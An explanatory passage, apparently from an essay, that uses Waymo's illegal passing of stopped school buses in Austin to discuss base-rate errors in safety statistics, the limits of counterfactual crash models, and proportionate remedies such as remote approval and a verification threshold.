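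Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If only 500 of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed one danger in 250. An assessor who knew only that there were four failures might count them all as missed dangers, which sounds cautious, and calculate a miss rate of one in 12,500. Her estimate would be 50 times too low because she divided by all 50,000 decisions instead of the 500 that involved danger.

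A crash rate per mile has the same weakness as a measure of how cars handle stopped school buses, because almost none of the miles involve one. Citation counts leave out detail too. A car that rolls past just as the stop arm begins to open counts the same as one that drives on while a student is crossing, which Austin's district also reported.

Even more detailed logs wouldn't show what would have happened with a human driver. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles per hour, and that according to its peer-reviewed model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That estimate may be right, but the human driver was hypothetical. Salako and Muhammad point out that such simulations depend on the model behind them and may not be definitive.

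### A response that fits the fault

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request was well targeted, since it left the cars free to operate at other times, but it is less clear whether it would have prevented injuries.

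Waymo's figures imply that if its passengers had taken human-driven cars instead, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles. If one violation in 100 injures someone, the suspension would have needed to prevent about 300 violations per million miles to offset those crashes. Even if all 24 Austin violations had happened in a tenth of the cars' miles there, the rate would have been only about 11 per million miles.

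This favors Waymo, but it assumes that the cars' average advantage over human drivers holds in Austin, where the independent study found the opposite. It also counts a child hit at a bus stop the same as a passenger with a bruised neck. Given these doubts, the district had good reason to ask for some measure, and one narrower than a suspension could have had fewer downsides. For example, Waymo could have required two remote workers to agree before a car passed a possible school bus, much as the bookkeeper can keep her assistant and check its readings.

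The district and the company could also agree on what would restore trust. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 100,000 stopped buses would take about 300,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take about 100 school weeks, or nearly three school years, though a larger fleet would need less time. Someone other than Waymo would have to check the count, and a major software change could mean restarting it.
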